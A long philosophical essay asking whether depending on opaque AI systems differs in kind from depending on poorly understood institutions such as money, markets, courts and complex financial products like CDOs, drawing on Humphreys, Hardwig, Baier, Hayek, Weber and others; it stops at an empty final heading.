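# Is relying on opaque AI different in kind from relying on institutions people do not understand?

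## Opacity, dependence and what a difference in kind would be

People rely every day on institutions they cannot explain. An institution here is a lasting system of rules and roles that many people keep going, such as money, a court or a market. A participant is anyone who acts within an institution or is subject to it, whether or not they understand it. People now also rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that run on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) that a training process, not a programmer, sets from data. Even the engineers who build these systems cannot fully explain them. Philosophers disagree about whether depending on such a system is something new or a continuation of the way people have always depended on institutions.

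A card payment is an everyday example of the older dependence on institutions people do not understand. In the Bank of England's *How do card payments work?* (2019), someone taps a debit card to buy a coffee, the reader beeps, and her balance goes down a few hours or days later. In between, the firm that handles the shop's card payments (the acquirer) sends a request through a card scheme such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves the request, declines it or asks for further proof of identity. According to an infographic by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, the acquirer then settles with the shop the same day or later, depending on their contract, and charges the shop for the service.

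The payer usually doesn't know which firms handled her request, what rules her bank used to screen it for fraud, what fee the shop paid or when any money moved. Paying by card is still reasonable, because the card has worked hundreds of times, a coffee costs little, and a mistake will show up on a statement she can read. The issuing bank also guarantees payments that conform to the scheme's rules, according to the European Central Bank's definition as relayed by the trade publication Silicon Canals, so the shop can hand over the coffee before any money is transferred. In the United States, regulation limits a credit card holder's liability to $50, as Johansson (2016) notes in *Flow of information*.

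Her grounds are of two sorts. A kettle can have a good track record too, but a kettle cannot owe anyone a refund.

### Opacity is opacity to someone

The standard term for the payer's lack of knowledge, epistemic opacity, comes from the philosophy of computing. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for judging its results. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them.

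The first definition requires only one relevant element that X does not know, so nearly everything in a modern society is opaque to nearly everyone. Essential opacity requires much more. Nothing in the payer's nature prevents her from studying payment systems for a year and losing much of her ignorance. Humphreys thought that most computer simulations are different because their computations are, in practice, too fast and complex for any person or team to retrace or follow. But a person with a hundred thousand years to spare might follow a long computation step by step, so whether this is "impossible" under his definition depends on whether a human lifespan is part of human nature. Humphreys clearly meant limits of this kind to count, since he held that, because of computational science, philosophers must ask what is possible in practice as well as in principle.

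Both definitions refer to an agent, and the first also refers to a time. A process can be called opaque only relative to some agent. The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* gives an example from revolutionary France, where Prony divided the work of computing large mathematical tables among many human calculators. Each calculator understood one step and could be unaware of the rest. The mathematician in charge could, in principle, check every step, so the process was opaque to the calculators but not to him. Which elements of a process are relevant also depends on the agent. In Humphreys' example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

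Later writers have amended this picture. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. *Opacity thought through*, an article on computer simulations, makes the degree depend on how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. If they are right, showing that a neural network is more opaque than a bank establishes only a difference in degree. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to the habit of tracing opacity to the limits of the people who face it, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. Opacity could still always be opacity to someone, because the question of whom a system is opaque to is separate from the question of what makes it opaque.

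### Grounds that no single knower has

Opacity matters partly because people act on things they have not checked for themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this is unavoidable. He began with examples of things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. Epistemic dependence means holding a belief, or acting, on grounds that someone or something else has and you do not.

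In Hardwig's account of epistemic dependence, person A has evidence for a proposition p, while person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that B can then rationally believe p, even if B could never carry out A's inquiry, judge its quality or understand A's reasons. B's reasons are odd, though, because they concern whether A has done the necessary work and do not strengthen the case for p itself. A chain of such appeals supports nothing unless it ends with someone who has the evidence.

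Hardwig argued that B's good reasons to think A has evidence for p are not themselves evidence for p. If a second expert, C, had evidence against p, only A's evidence could rebut it, not B's confidence in A. Hardwig added that even if a critic counts B's reasons as "evidence", most of his argument survives so long as those reasons depend on A's. His main argument for calling B rational is that if people may believe only what they have evidence for themselves, they become less rational as their culture comes to know more.

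B, the layperson, can still reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thought that such suspicions carry more weight from laypeople than from the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument itself and will discover any bias.

In Hardwig's best-known example, unlike the cases so far, nobody has all the evidence. He reproduced the first page of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of high-energy photons produced short-lived "charmed" particles. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places divided the analysis. They went through over two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events.

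Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed, built and maintained the machinery. Hardwig conceded that this was an extreme case, though only slightly extreme for particle physics. Of 42 articles in the field that one leading journal published over three months of 1983, only five had a single author.

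Hardwig left his readers with a choice about who knows what the paper reports. Either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does. De Ridder (2014), in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, developed the second option, arguing that scientists can depend on one another so strongly that only a collective can meet the requirement of justification. Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991 and called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge" (quoted in Koskinen 2023, *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*).

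The 99 physicists depended on one another in different ways. One who had examined photographs herself could have rechecked a colleague's batch, but she had to take the word of the engineers who built the equipment. Wagenknecht (2014) drew this distinction in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, using both theory and field observation. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if she lacks the expertise to carry out the colleague's work independently and to assess it in depth, and translucent if she has that expertise. Wagenknecht stressed that many real cases fall between the two. Although the term "opaque" was defined for science, it also fits the card payer's dependence on her bank's fraud checks well.

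Opaque dependence is easy to confuse with an opaque process. A payer's dependence on a bank's checks may be opaque even when the analyst who wrote the checks understands them perfectly. If a process were essentially opaque to every human, there would be no such analyst to turn to.

### Reliance and trust

A physicist who cannot check her colleague's work needs him to be competent and not to have made up the numbers. Philosophers describe this second need by distinguishing trust from reliance, and most start from Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trusting people means relying on their good will towards you, rather than on their habits, fear or interest in profit. She imagined a local shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may still buy there, counting on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They rely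 on the shop's food without trusting as they used to. Her other example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours reportedly used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

Baier wrote that the trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down", but philosophers often shorten the distinction to the slogan that trust can be betrayed while reliance can only be disappointed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that much of the later literature has lost the second half of Baier's phrase. A goalkeeper whose defender fails to cover the near post has grounds to feel let down, but it would be strange for her to feel betrayed. The correction is fair, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between trust and reliance. From here on, trust means reliance on an agent whom others can hold responsible and who can therefore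 betray them or, in milder cases, let them down. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work.

By that standard, the card payer relies on the reader and may also trust the bank. If the reader breaks, she is just unlucky, but if the bank refuses a refund it owes her, she has a complaint and someone to make it to. Some philosophers prefer a thinner notion of trust. Koskinen cites Philip Nickel's account, on which trusting something means believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. In that sense, one can trust a machine. The choice of definition matters less than whether having someone to hold responsible is part of what makes dependence acceptable. It is for the many philosophers who think that shared scientific work requires trust as well as reliance (the necessary trust view).

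### Three tests for a difference in kind

AI systems and institutions differ in many ways, but most of these differences don't settle whether relying on one is different in kind from relying on the other. Neural networks necessarily have weights, unlike courts, but that fact alone doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on either. A proposed difference therefore has to pass three tests.

One test for a difference in kind is whether one class necessarily has a feature that the other lacks. A tendency is not enough, because the claim fails if one institution has the supposedly distinctive feature of AI or one AI system lacks it.

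**Justification.** A feature passes this test if it changes what justifies relying on the system, so that grounds good enough for relying on a bank or a laboratory are missing or no longer sufficient. The weights fail it.

One test of a difference in kind is whether it remains however much effort people spend on removing it. If a bank's fraud rules are opaque to customers only because the bank keeps them secret, they fail this test, since publishing them in plain language would remove the opacity. Essential opacity looks certain to pass, because it is defined as opacity that people cannot remove, but it is hard to decide whether a given process is essentially opaque. Humphreys's critics Frigg and Reiss considered what would happen if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can now handle. They thought the model's relation to the world would stay the same. Humphreys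 replied that exact solutions would remove the opacity between the model and its application. Better mathematics may therefore remove some opacity that looks permanent.

A difference can be large enough that it ought to change how people behave without being a difference in kind. If the charm experiment had produced only 200 photographs, a physicist who doubted the result could have looked at each for a minute and finished in an afternoon. Her confidence would then have rested on what she saw. At the same pace, two million photographs would take her more than sixteen years of full-time work, so she has to rely instead on her colleagues' competence and honesty, the method they agreed on, and perhaps a check of a small sample. What justifies her reliance has changed, so the difference passes the justification test. It fails the necessity test because the two experiments differ only in the number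 of photographs. No particular photograph turns a small experiment into a large one, and a bigger team or a more patient physicist would raise the number that could be checked.

Philosophers have already had a similar argument about computer simulation. Frigg and Reiss held that simulation raises "few if any new philosophical problems", and Humphreys replied that it pushes human beings away from the centre of the search for knowledge. One view of opaque AI is that relying on it is not different in kind, since natural, psychological and social processes were opaque in Humphreys' sense long before there were computers, as a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes. The opposing view, which Koskinen's argument about science supports, is that it is different in kind, because people used to depend on the opaque work of other people, who could answer for it, and now also depend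 on opaque systems, which cannot answer for theirs.

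## How people use institutions and rules they do not understand

Both views assume that people can sensibly use an institution they cannot explain. A buyer can act on a price, and a cook can follow a recipe, without knowing the reasons behind them. Economists, sociologists and anthropologists have studied how this works and when it fails.

### Acting on a price

In the best-known account of markets, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has in full. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which properties have just become available. Hayek thought that such facts could not reach a central planner as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on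 those differences. Markets are opaque in this account because many people each hold a small part of the relevant information.

In Hayek's example, a source of tin dries up or someone finds a profitable new use for it. The few traders who know about the change act first, and the price rises. A food canner sees only the higher price, so he uses less tin and sells some of his products in glass jars. His extra demand raises the price of glass, so other people use less of it. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, the substitutes for those substitutes and everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although nobody has ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

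The canner only needs to know how much harder tin has become to get, compared with the other things he could use, not whether a mine closed or a new use appeared. On Hayek's account, the market works without anyone surveying the whole of it because each trader's limited view overlaps with the views of others. He compared producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He did not claim that the adjustments were perfect, and he thought that prices worked less well as they became more rigid. He also thought that nobody had designed the system and that people had "stumbled upon it without understanding it".

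The canner doesn't need to know why tin is expensive to be right to save it. If a speculator is hoarding tin, the price is a poor guide to how much tin there is in the world, but the canner still has to pay it. He relies on the price as a cost, not as evidence of how much tin there is. An investor who takes a high share price as evidence that a company is sound also needs a reason to think that the people trading the shares know what they are doing.

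### Trams, money and the belief that one could find out

Three decades before Hayek, the German sociologist Max Weber described this ignorance as a general feature of modern life. In *Ueber einige Kategorien der verstehenden Soziologie*, an essay on the basic concepts of interpretive sociology, Weber (1913) compared the multiplication table to a despot's decree, because adults impose it on children, who accept it as binding before they understand its reasons or even its purpose. The children check their sums with other procedures they have practised, not with algebra. Weber thought that adults use trams, lifts and guns in much the same way, and that even a tram driver or a gunsmith may only partly know the science involved. People who use money cannot say how it gets its peculiar properties, and specialists argue fiercely about the question.

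Weber wrote that while a new law is still being debated, the people it affects most can usually see its purpose. Once the law has become routine, people may forget its purpose, or the purpose may change, until only a tiny fraction of judges and lawyers know why the rule was made. The public knows just enough to stay out of serious trouble. He added that the people who know best how a rule works in practice are those who intend to break it or get round it.

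Weber distinguished four groups of people by how they relate to a deliberately designed set of rules. Some impose the rules for purposes of their own. Officials interpret and apply them, often without knowing those purposes. Others learn as much about the rules as their private business requires. Most people do what custom has taught them and may not know that the rules exist, so even deliberately designed rules are followed mainly out of habit.

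Weber returned to the subject in a 1917 Munich lecture, published as *Science as a Vocation* (1919). He said that a streetcar passenger who isn't a physicist has no idea how the car starts moving, and doesn't need to know as long as he can count on it. Weber bet that almost every economist in the hall would explain differently how money can buy things. He claimed that people in pre-industrial societies, whom he called "savages", know far more about their own tools. Modern people, he said, instead believe that they could find out how things work whenever they wanted to. In the 1913 essay he had described two such beliefs. One is that everyday things, from lifts to law courts, are human products that people can in principle understand and control. The other is that these things work according to known rules, so people can calculate how the things will behave.

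The belief that one could find out how things work is at best true of each thing taken singly. A streetcar passenger could take a course in electrical engineering, but he wouldn't have time to study everything he uses. Money is harder to understand because, on Weber's own evidence, economists disagree about why it buys what it does. A lawyer looking for the purpose of an old rule may discover that nobody wrote it down. And if Hayek was right about local knowledge, no amount of study would give anyone all the facts behind the price of tin.

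So the belief that people could find out how an institution works is false of some institutions they reasonably use. The passenger and the shopper seem to need Weber's other belief instead, that the tram will run and the shop will take the banknote. If being able to find out how a system works were what justified relying on it, people would lack that justification for relying on neural networks that their own builders cannot explain, and also for relying on money.

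A weaker version of Weber's claim is that somebody could find out how something works, even if the user could not. This version fits the tram well, because the passenger's ignorance matters less when an engineer can trace and repair a fault.

### Trust in systems

Later sociologists asked what people rely on when they lack this knowledge. In *Trust* (1968), Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust in persons from trust in systems. He argued that someone who accepts money trusts that the monetary system will keep working, and need not know or trust any of the people who run it. She acquires this trust by using money and repeatedly finding that it works. Luhmann thought trust in a system was in one way sturdier than trust in a person, because a single failed payment looks like an exception, while a small betrayal can end a friendship. But she can hardly check the system herself, so she also has to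 rely on experts to keep it under control.

Anthony Giddens developed a similar idea in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). People who climb the stairs at home rely on the knowledge of architects and builders they have never met. That knowledge is part of what Giddens called an expert system. People mostly encounter such systems through their representatives, at what he called access points. For example, a flight attendant's calm manner reassures nervous passengers, although they learn very little about the engines from it.

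Both men used "trust" more broadly than Baier did, and much of what they described is what she would call reliance. But an access point, such as a clerk at a bank counter, can take complaints as well as reassure people. A company that sells an AI product can also employ people to take complaints.

### How wrong people can be about their own institutions

Weber's users of money didn't know why money works, but they knew which coins and notes were money. Some philosophers think a community must have this second kind of knowledge. The argument starts from John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), which traced institutional facts to rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Americans, for example, accept that notes from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States. People can pay with these notes because they collectively accept them as money,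 not because of anything about the paper itself.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, worked out what this implies about knowledge. Her principle for concrete institutional things, such as banknotes, is that x belongs to an institutional kind K if and only if there is a set of conditions C such that:

- the group collectively accepts that anything meeting C is a K, and
- x meets C.

Suppose that a group accepts that all cowry shells are money. Then every cowry shell is money in that group, and the group could not later discover that it had been wrong, because its acceptance is what makes the shells money. The group also could not have money while knowing nothing about what money is, because there would be no money unless it accepted some conditions for being money. Gold, by contrast, existed before anyone had thought about it, and everyone could be mistaken about what makes something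 gold.

Thomasson limited this privilege to the conditions that a group accepts as sufficient. The group can be wrong about much else. Its members may believe that God appointed their king, when in fact he is king because they accept him as one. An individual member may not know the conditions, and outsiders can be wrong about all of them.

The principle does not apply to recessions. In another 2003 article, Thomasson pointed out that an economy can be in recession even if nobody regards anything as a recession. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, reports that Searle conceded this in 2010 but described recessions as "systematic fallouts" of institutions that do depend on people's attitudes towards them. Khalidi noted that Searle had neither explained what he meant nor justified the claim in detail.

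Khalidi sorted social phenomena by how much they depend on people having the relevant concept. Recessions and racism can exist without anyone having a concept of them. Money requires people to have the concept of money, but nobody has to recognise each piece of it. A ten-dollar bill that drops from the printing press into a crack in the floor is still a ten-dollar bill. For someone to be prime minister, people must have a concept of the office, and officials must regard her as holding it.

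Khalidi also thought that people could be wrong about cases where Searle had made their opinion decisive. Searle imagined a cocktail party in Paris that got so out of hand that it caused more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz. He argued that it would still not be a war, because something is a war only if people think it is one. Khalidi replied that two countries could drift from a border skirmish into a war without anyone recognising it at the time. Historians might later call it a war because of the number of troops, the casualties and how long the fighting lasted. Khalidi said that everyone at the party could be mistaken too, and that it might really have been a brawl.

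The Italian philosopher Francesco Guala has objected that theories of collective acceptance imply that people cannot be wrong about their own institutions. In *Understanding Institutions* (2016), he treated institutions as rules that people have an incentive to follow as long as others follow them too. On this view, a banknote works because each person expects others to take it as payment, and agreeing to call it money would not keep it working if those expectations collapsed.

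Someone who knows an official classification knows how officials will treat a thing, but may know little about the thing itself. According to Smit and Buekens (2023), institutions revise their classifications in response to regulatory pressure, not to describe the world better. This is why governments can legally classify ketchup as a vegetable, or decline to recognise Somaliland as a country even though it governs itself, defends its borders and issues its own currency.

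The knowledge Thomasson described is therefore real but limited. It does distinguish institutions from AI, because a group that uses money must know something about what counts as money, whereas a neural network would behave the same way whatever its users accepted about it. But this difference does little to justify relying on institutions. A shopkeeper who knows which notes count as money can safely accept one today, though she still can't tell whether it will buy as much next year or whether a recession is about to drive away her customers.

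### Rules whose reasons nobody remembers

Hayek thought that his point about prices also applied to language and to most of what people inherit from earlier generations. He wrote that we constantly follow rules "whose meaning we do not understand" and so benefit from knowledge we don't have ourselves. He thought these rules grew out of older habits that had proved successful, but the price system was the only case he described in detail.

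The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter varieties of cassava, a starchy root, can release poisonous cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling the roots alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the harm from the remaining cyanide takes years to appear. A cook who left out the longest steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, while slowly poisoning her family. Portuguese traders took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

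In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people could arrive at such a procedure without understanding it. They asked volunteers to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that the volunteer could move towards the hub or the rim. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and on where they put its centre of mass.

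The volunteers worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, and the next person saw the settings and speeds of the last two tries. The researchers also tested the volunteers' understanding by asking them to predict which of two wheels would go faster. Over the course of a chain the wheels got faster, but the volunteers' predictions did not get better. In a second set of chains, each volunteer also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked for the next person. The theories made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Most of them dealt with only one of the two factors, and people who inherited them explored fewer possibilities.

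The finding is disputed. François Osiurak and colleagues partially repeated the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021) and found that people's understanding improved along with the wheel. The volunteers in the original experiment also chose what to try and could see how fast each wheel went, whereas a cassava cook would have to wait years to learn that a shortcut was harmful. So even if Derex and colleagues are right, their experiment supports the claim that people can improve a tool without a correct theory of it, but it doesn't explain how people came to keep a precaution whose benefits they could not see. Henrich's explanation is that people copy the practices of successful and respected members of their group, including steps that seem pointless, and that groups with better practices tend to do better.

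A rule's long survival is some reason to follow it, but only if harmful versions would have died out and conditions have not changed much since. Custom can also preserve a useless rule for a long time if it does little damage. Training a neural network likewise keeps changes that improve its results whether or not anyone knows why they help, so the lack of a known reason cannot by itself make AI different in kind.

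### Governing people one cannot see

Schliesser argued in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) that rulers, too, depend on processes they cannot follow. He adapted Humphreys' idea of opacity to people who have to make decisions. In this sense, a process is opaque if the person responsible cannot follow, in time to act, the steps that lead from a known input to a known and desirable output.

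Schliesser found a political version of the problem in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The ruler of a large country cannot be everywhere, so he appoints officials to act for him, but then he cannot see what they are doing. Schliesser followed the problem further in another post, *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining*. The ruler might appoint inspectors to watch the officials, or set up a census and registers of births and property to see the population more clearly. But then somebody has to check the inspectors and make sense of the registers, and so on.

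Schliesser argues that managing this kind of ignorance has been part of the art of government since the eighteenth century. Auditors check officials' work, the state keeps records that others can rely on, and courts decide which record is right when two conflict. A company that buys a permit in an emissions-trading scheme, for example, depends on official facts about who owns what, how much each plant emits and how emissions convert into credits, not all of which it could establish for itself. These facts can be wrong, and Schliesser accepts that courts are partly opaque too, but their slow and costly procedures give people a way to settle disputes.

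Schliesser concludes that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind today's chatbots, intensify an old problem of government but do not create a new kind of problem. When an office uses an LLM, the LLM may replace steps that a supervisor could have followed, and those steps may have helped the office manage opacity. Schliesser worries most that failures will be harder to learn from. After a plane crash, investigators work backwards from the flight recorder and the wreckage to find the cause. After an LLM failure, they may be able to tell which output contributed to it, but not which instructions or internal states produced that output. He knew of no equivalent of a flight recorder for LLMs. He is less consistent about whether this difficulty is new, calling it a "familiar" side effect on the blog Crooked Timber but "a new kind" in a shorter version of the same post.

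One reader, D. S. Battistoli, objected in the comments that a ruler can always send an auditor afterwards to find out why a bureaucracy did what it did. Officials may lie or forget, but the auditor can in principle get an answer, while Battistoli thought no auditor could trace how an LLM had produced its output. Schliesser replied that he would not rule out LLMs becoming easier to audit. The objection also overstates how easy bureaucracies are to audit. An auditor may establish which clerk refused an application and under which rule, but if Weber was right about old laws, the clerk may not know what the rule is for, and there may be nobody left who does.

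## Financial systems that insiders could not see through

Battistoli assumed that an auditor can always find out afterwards why an institution acted as it did. Modern finance is the hardest case for that assumption, and for the wider belief that someone inside an institution always understands it. In 2007 and 2008, bankers, credit-rating agencies and central bankers were among those who could not explain what was happening.

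### From a mortgage to a CDO-squared

A bank that lends money for a house may wait decades to get it all back. To get cash sooner, it can sell the right to the repayments. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) gives a simplified example in which a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. If 10% of borrowers default, the bank can expect $90 million. It divides this income into two slices, called tranches. The senior tranche gets the first $80 million that comes in, and the junior tranche gets the rest.

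The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent of one another, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. Nor does the buyer have to know the default rate exactly. If it is 15% instead of 10%, the mortgages together are worth $5 million less, but the senior tranche loses only about $150,000 on average. (Arora and colleagues put its chance of paying in full at 99.9% even then, but the correct figure is about 93%.)

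The senior tranche's safety depends on defaults being independent. Suppose instead that house prices usually hold up and 5% of borrowers default, but one time in ten prices collapse and 55% default. The average default rate is still 10%, but the senior tranche now has a one-in-ten chance of paying $45 million instead of $80 million.

Real pools were much larger. *Rethinking the financial network* (Haldane, 2009) gives typical figures. A residential mortgage-backed security held 5,000 mortgages. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) bought tranches of 150 such securities and divided the income from them into tranches of its own. A CDO-squared did the same with tranches of 125 CDOs. Repeated pooling spreads the risk that one town or one lender does badly, but it cannot protect investors against a nationwide fall in house prices.

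### How much there was to read

Haldane, who was then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, asked how many pages a careful investor would have to read. He counted 200 pages for the prospectus of a mortgage-backed security and 300 each for those of a CDO and a CDO-squared. The page counts are therefore:

- CDO: 300 + (150 × 200) = 30,300 pages
- CDO-squared: 300 + (125 × 30,300) = 3,787,800 pages

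Haldane's own figure for the CDO-squared, more than a billion pages, is too high because his table multiplies by the 300 pages of each CDO prospectus when it should add them. Journalists, including those at the Columbia Journalism Review, repeated the figure.

The mistake matters because it misrepresents the kind of obstacle investors faced. One person reading a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to read a billion pages. The correct total would take about 32 years, less work than the charm experiment that Hardwig described, and it would take less still if the CDOs held some of the same securities. A large bank could have hired 32 people to do the reading in a year. But it had little reason to do so for one product among many, and the readers could not have learned from the prospectuses whether the borrowers, who could number nearly 94 million, were going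 to pay.

Haldane also showed his audience a chart of how these products fitted together. He declined to describe it, saying he had too little time and doubted he had the ability.

### Hiding bad mortgages in public view

Arora and colleagues argued that a seller could publish everything about how its CDOs were put together and still cheat buyers who read it all. Their argument depends on some problems being easy to set but hard to solve. For example, anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 and get 39,888,977, but finding the two factors from the answer takes longer. If the answer were a thousand digits long, no ordinary computer could find the factors in any plausible time.

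Suppose a bank sorts its mortgages into classes by region and credit score. In a few classes, which Arora and colleagues call lemons, every borrower will default. In the others, each borrower has a 50% chance of defaulting, an unrealistic rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers have only a rough idea of how many there are. The bank sells many CDOs, each containing mortgages from many classes. Each CDO pays a fixed sum unless too many of its mortgages default.

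Suppose a CDO holds 400 mortgages and pays out unless more than 230 default. Without lemons, about 200 will default, give or take ten, and the CDO has roughly a one in 900 chance of failing. If 2% of all the mortgages are lemons and the bank distributes them at random, this CDO gets about eight, and its chance of failing rises to about one in 250. If the bank gives it 60 lemons instead, about 230 mortgages will default, and the CDO will fail almost half the time. The bank's other CDOs become slightly safer, but not nearly enough to offset this. A bank that concentrates its lemons in some of its CDOs therefore pays out less in total, and buyers who don't notice will pay the same price.

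A buyer with unlimited computing power could catch the bank without knowing which classes were lemons. She would check every possible group of classes for one that turned up too often in some set of CDOs, which would almost never happen by chance. But there are more than 10<sup>41</sup> ways to choose 20 classes out of 1,000, so no real buyer could check them all.

The result therefore holds only if there is no much quicker way to check. The CDOs can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each class, a dot for each CDO, and a line from each CDO to every class it draws on. The rigged CDOs and the lemon classes have unusually many lines between them. In a longer working paper with the same title, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) state the densest subgraph assumption, which is that, for certain sizes of diagram and of rigged patch, no algorithm can tell a rigged diagram from a random one in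 a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody has proved this. Cryptographers have proposed an encryption scheme that relies on a similar assumption, but Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest version consistent with what was known. A better algorithm would reduce how much a seller could hide. A seller who rigged too many CDOs would also leave a pattern that buyers could find.

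In some versions of the model, buyers could not prove that anyone had cheated them, even after losing their money. Battistoli's auditor could not prove it either, unless someone at the bank talked or had kept notes. Arora and colleagues showed how to design products that a seller could not rig, at least in their simple setting. They did not claim that any bank had cheated this way, and they warned that historical data might not show whether any had.

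Sellers could also use what they knew in simpler ways. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor help choose the mortgages behind Abacus, a CDO that the investor was betting against. The buyers, who did not know this, lost almost $1 billion within months. Goldman paid $550 million to settle the case.

In both the model and the SEC's account of Abacus, the products were opaque to the buyers and perhaps to any regulator, but the seller knew where the bad mortgages were. This is a problem of trust as well as knowledge, because the only person who could have told the buyer what she was getting stood to gain by keeping quiet.

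### When nobody needs to look

Some economists think that some ignorance is good for finance. *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system* (Holmstrom, 2015) starts with the example of a pawn shop. If a man who needs cash sells his watch, he and the buyer have to agree on what it is worth. If he pawns it, the pawnbroker only has to be sure that it would sell for more than the loan. Even if the pawnbroker thinks the watch is worth $80 and the owner thinks it is worth $150, they can agree on a loan of $40.

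Holmstrom argues that the markets in which banks and firms make short-term loans to each other work in the same way. Share traders spend a great deal on finding out what companies are worth, because every piece of news affects the price of a share. A lender with ample collateral doesn't need to do this, so loans can go through with "no questions asked". The trade would stop if one side suspected that the other knew more, but neither has that worry when neither knows much.

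*Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to bank deposits. Its model has two savers. The numbers here are invented to illustrate it. The first saver has $100 and will need $70 next year. A firm needs $50 now for a project that has a 90% chance of paying $100 in two years and a 10% chance of failing and paying nothing. If she funds the project herself, she will have only $50 next year, $20 less than she needs. She could try to sell her shares in the project then, but expert investors will be able to tell by that time whether it is going to fail, and if it is, nobody will buy her shares.

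A bank can solve her problem by keeping the firm's file secret. She deposits her $100, the bank invests $50 of it, and next year a second saver deposits another $100. The bank now has $150. It pays the first saver her $70 and keeps $80 for the second, who will also get a share of the project's income if it succeeds. That share can be large enough to make the deposit worthwhile if the second saver knows only that the project has a 10% chance of failing. If she knew it would fail, she would keep her money, since the bank would return only $80 of her $100. Checking would save her $20 one time in ten, or $2 on average, so she won't check if it costs more than $2.

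Dang and colleagues also assume that the bank itself cannot interpret the part of the file that shows whether the project will fail. The bank knows enough to choose a worthwhile project, but neither the savers nor the bank knows how it will turn out. In this model the savers can sensibly rely on the bank even though nobody involved knows whether the project will fail, and they would be worse off if the second saver knew.

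Publishing the file would end this deliberate opacity, so it fails the test of whether a difference would remain however hard people tried to remove it. There is good evidence that real banks are opaque. Dang and colleagues cite research showing that government examiners discover facts about banks that investors did not know. But this evidence doesn't show that the secrecy does more good than harm. In the slides for a talk, Holmstrom called it "an unpleasant trade-off", because the same ignorance that makes trading easy also hides risks to the whole system and makes a crisis more costly.

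Deposit insurance gives an ordinary saver a much simpler reason not to examine her bank's finances. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank. A saver within that limit will get her money back even if the bank fails, so she doesn't have to worry, as an uninsured saver does, about whether the bank's loans are good or whether other savers are about to withdraw their money.

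An incomplete guarantee can leave a bank open to a run, as happened at the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007. The British scheme then fully covered only the first £2,000 of a deposit and 90% of the next £33,000. When news came out that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency help, customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The government guaranteed their deposits on Monday 17 September, and the queues soon disappeared, even though customers knew no more about the bank's mortgages than before.

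Even when deposits are insured, someone has to understand the bank. Insured savers have no reason to avoid a reckless bank, so the government has to send examiners. Savers rely on these examiners, who keep their findings secret, and on an insurer that owes them money if the bank fails. Such insurance could also cover losses from an AI system, but only where money can make up for the harm.

### Who knew what in 2008

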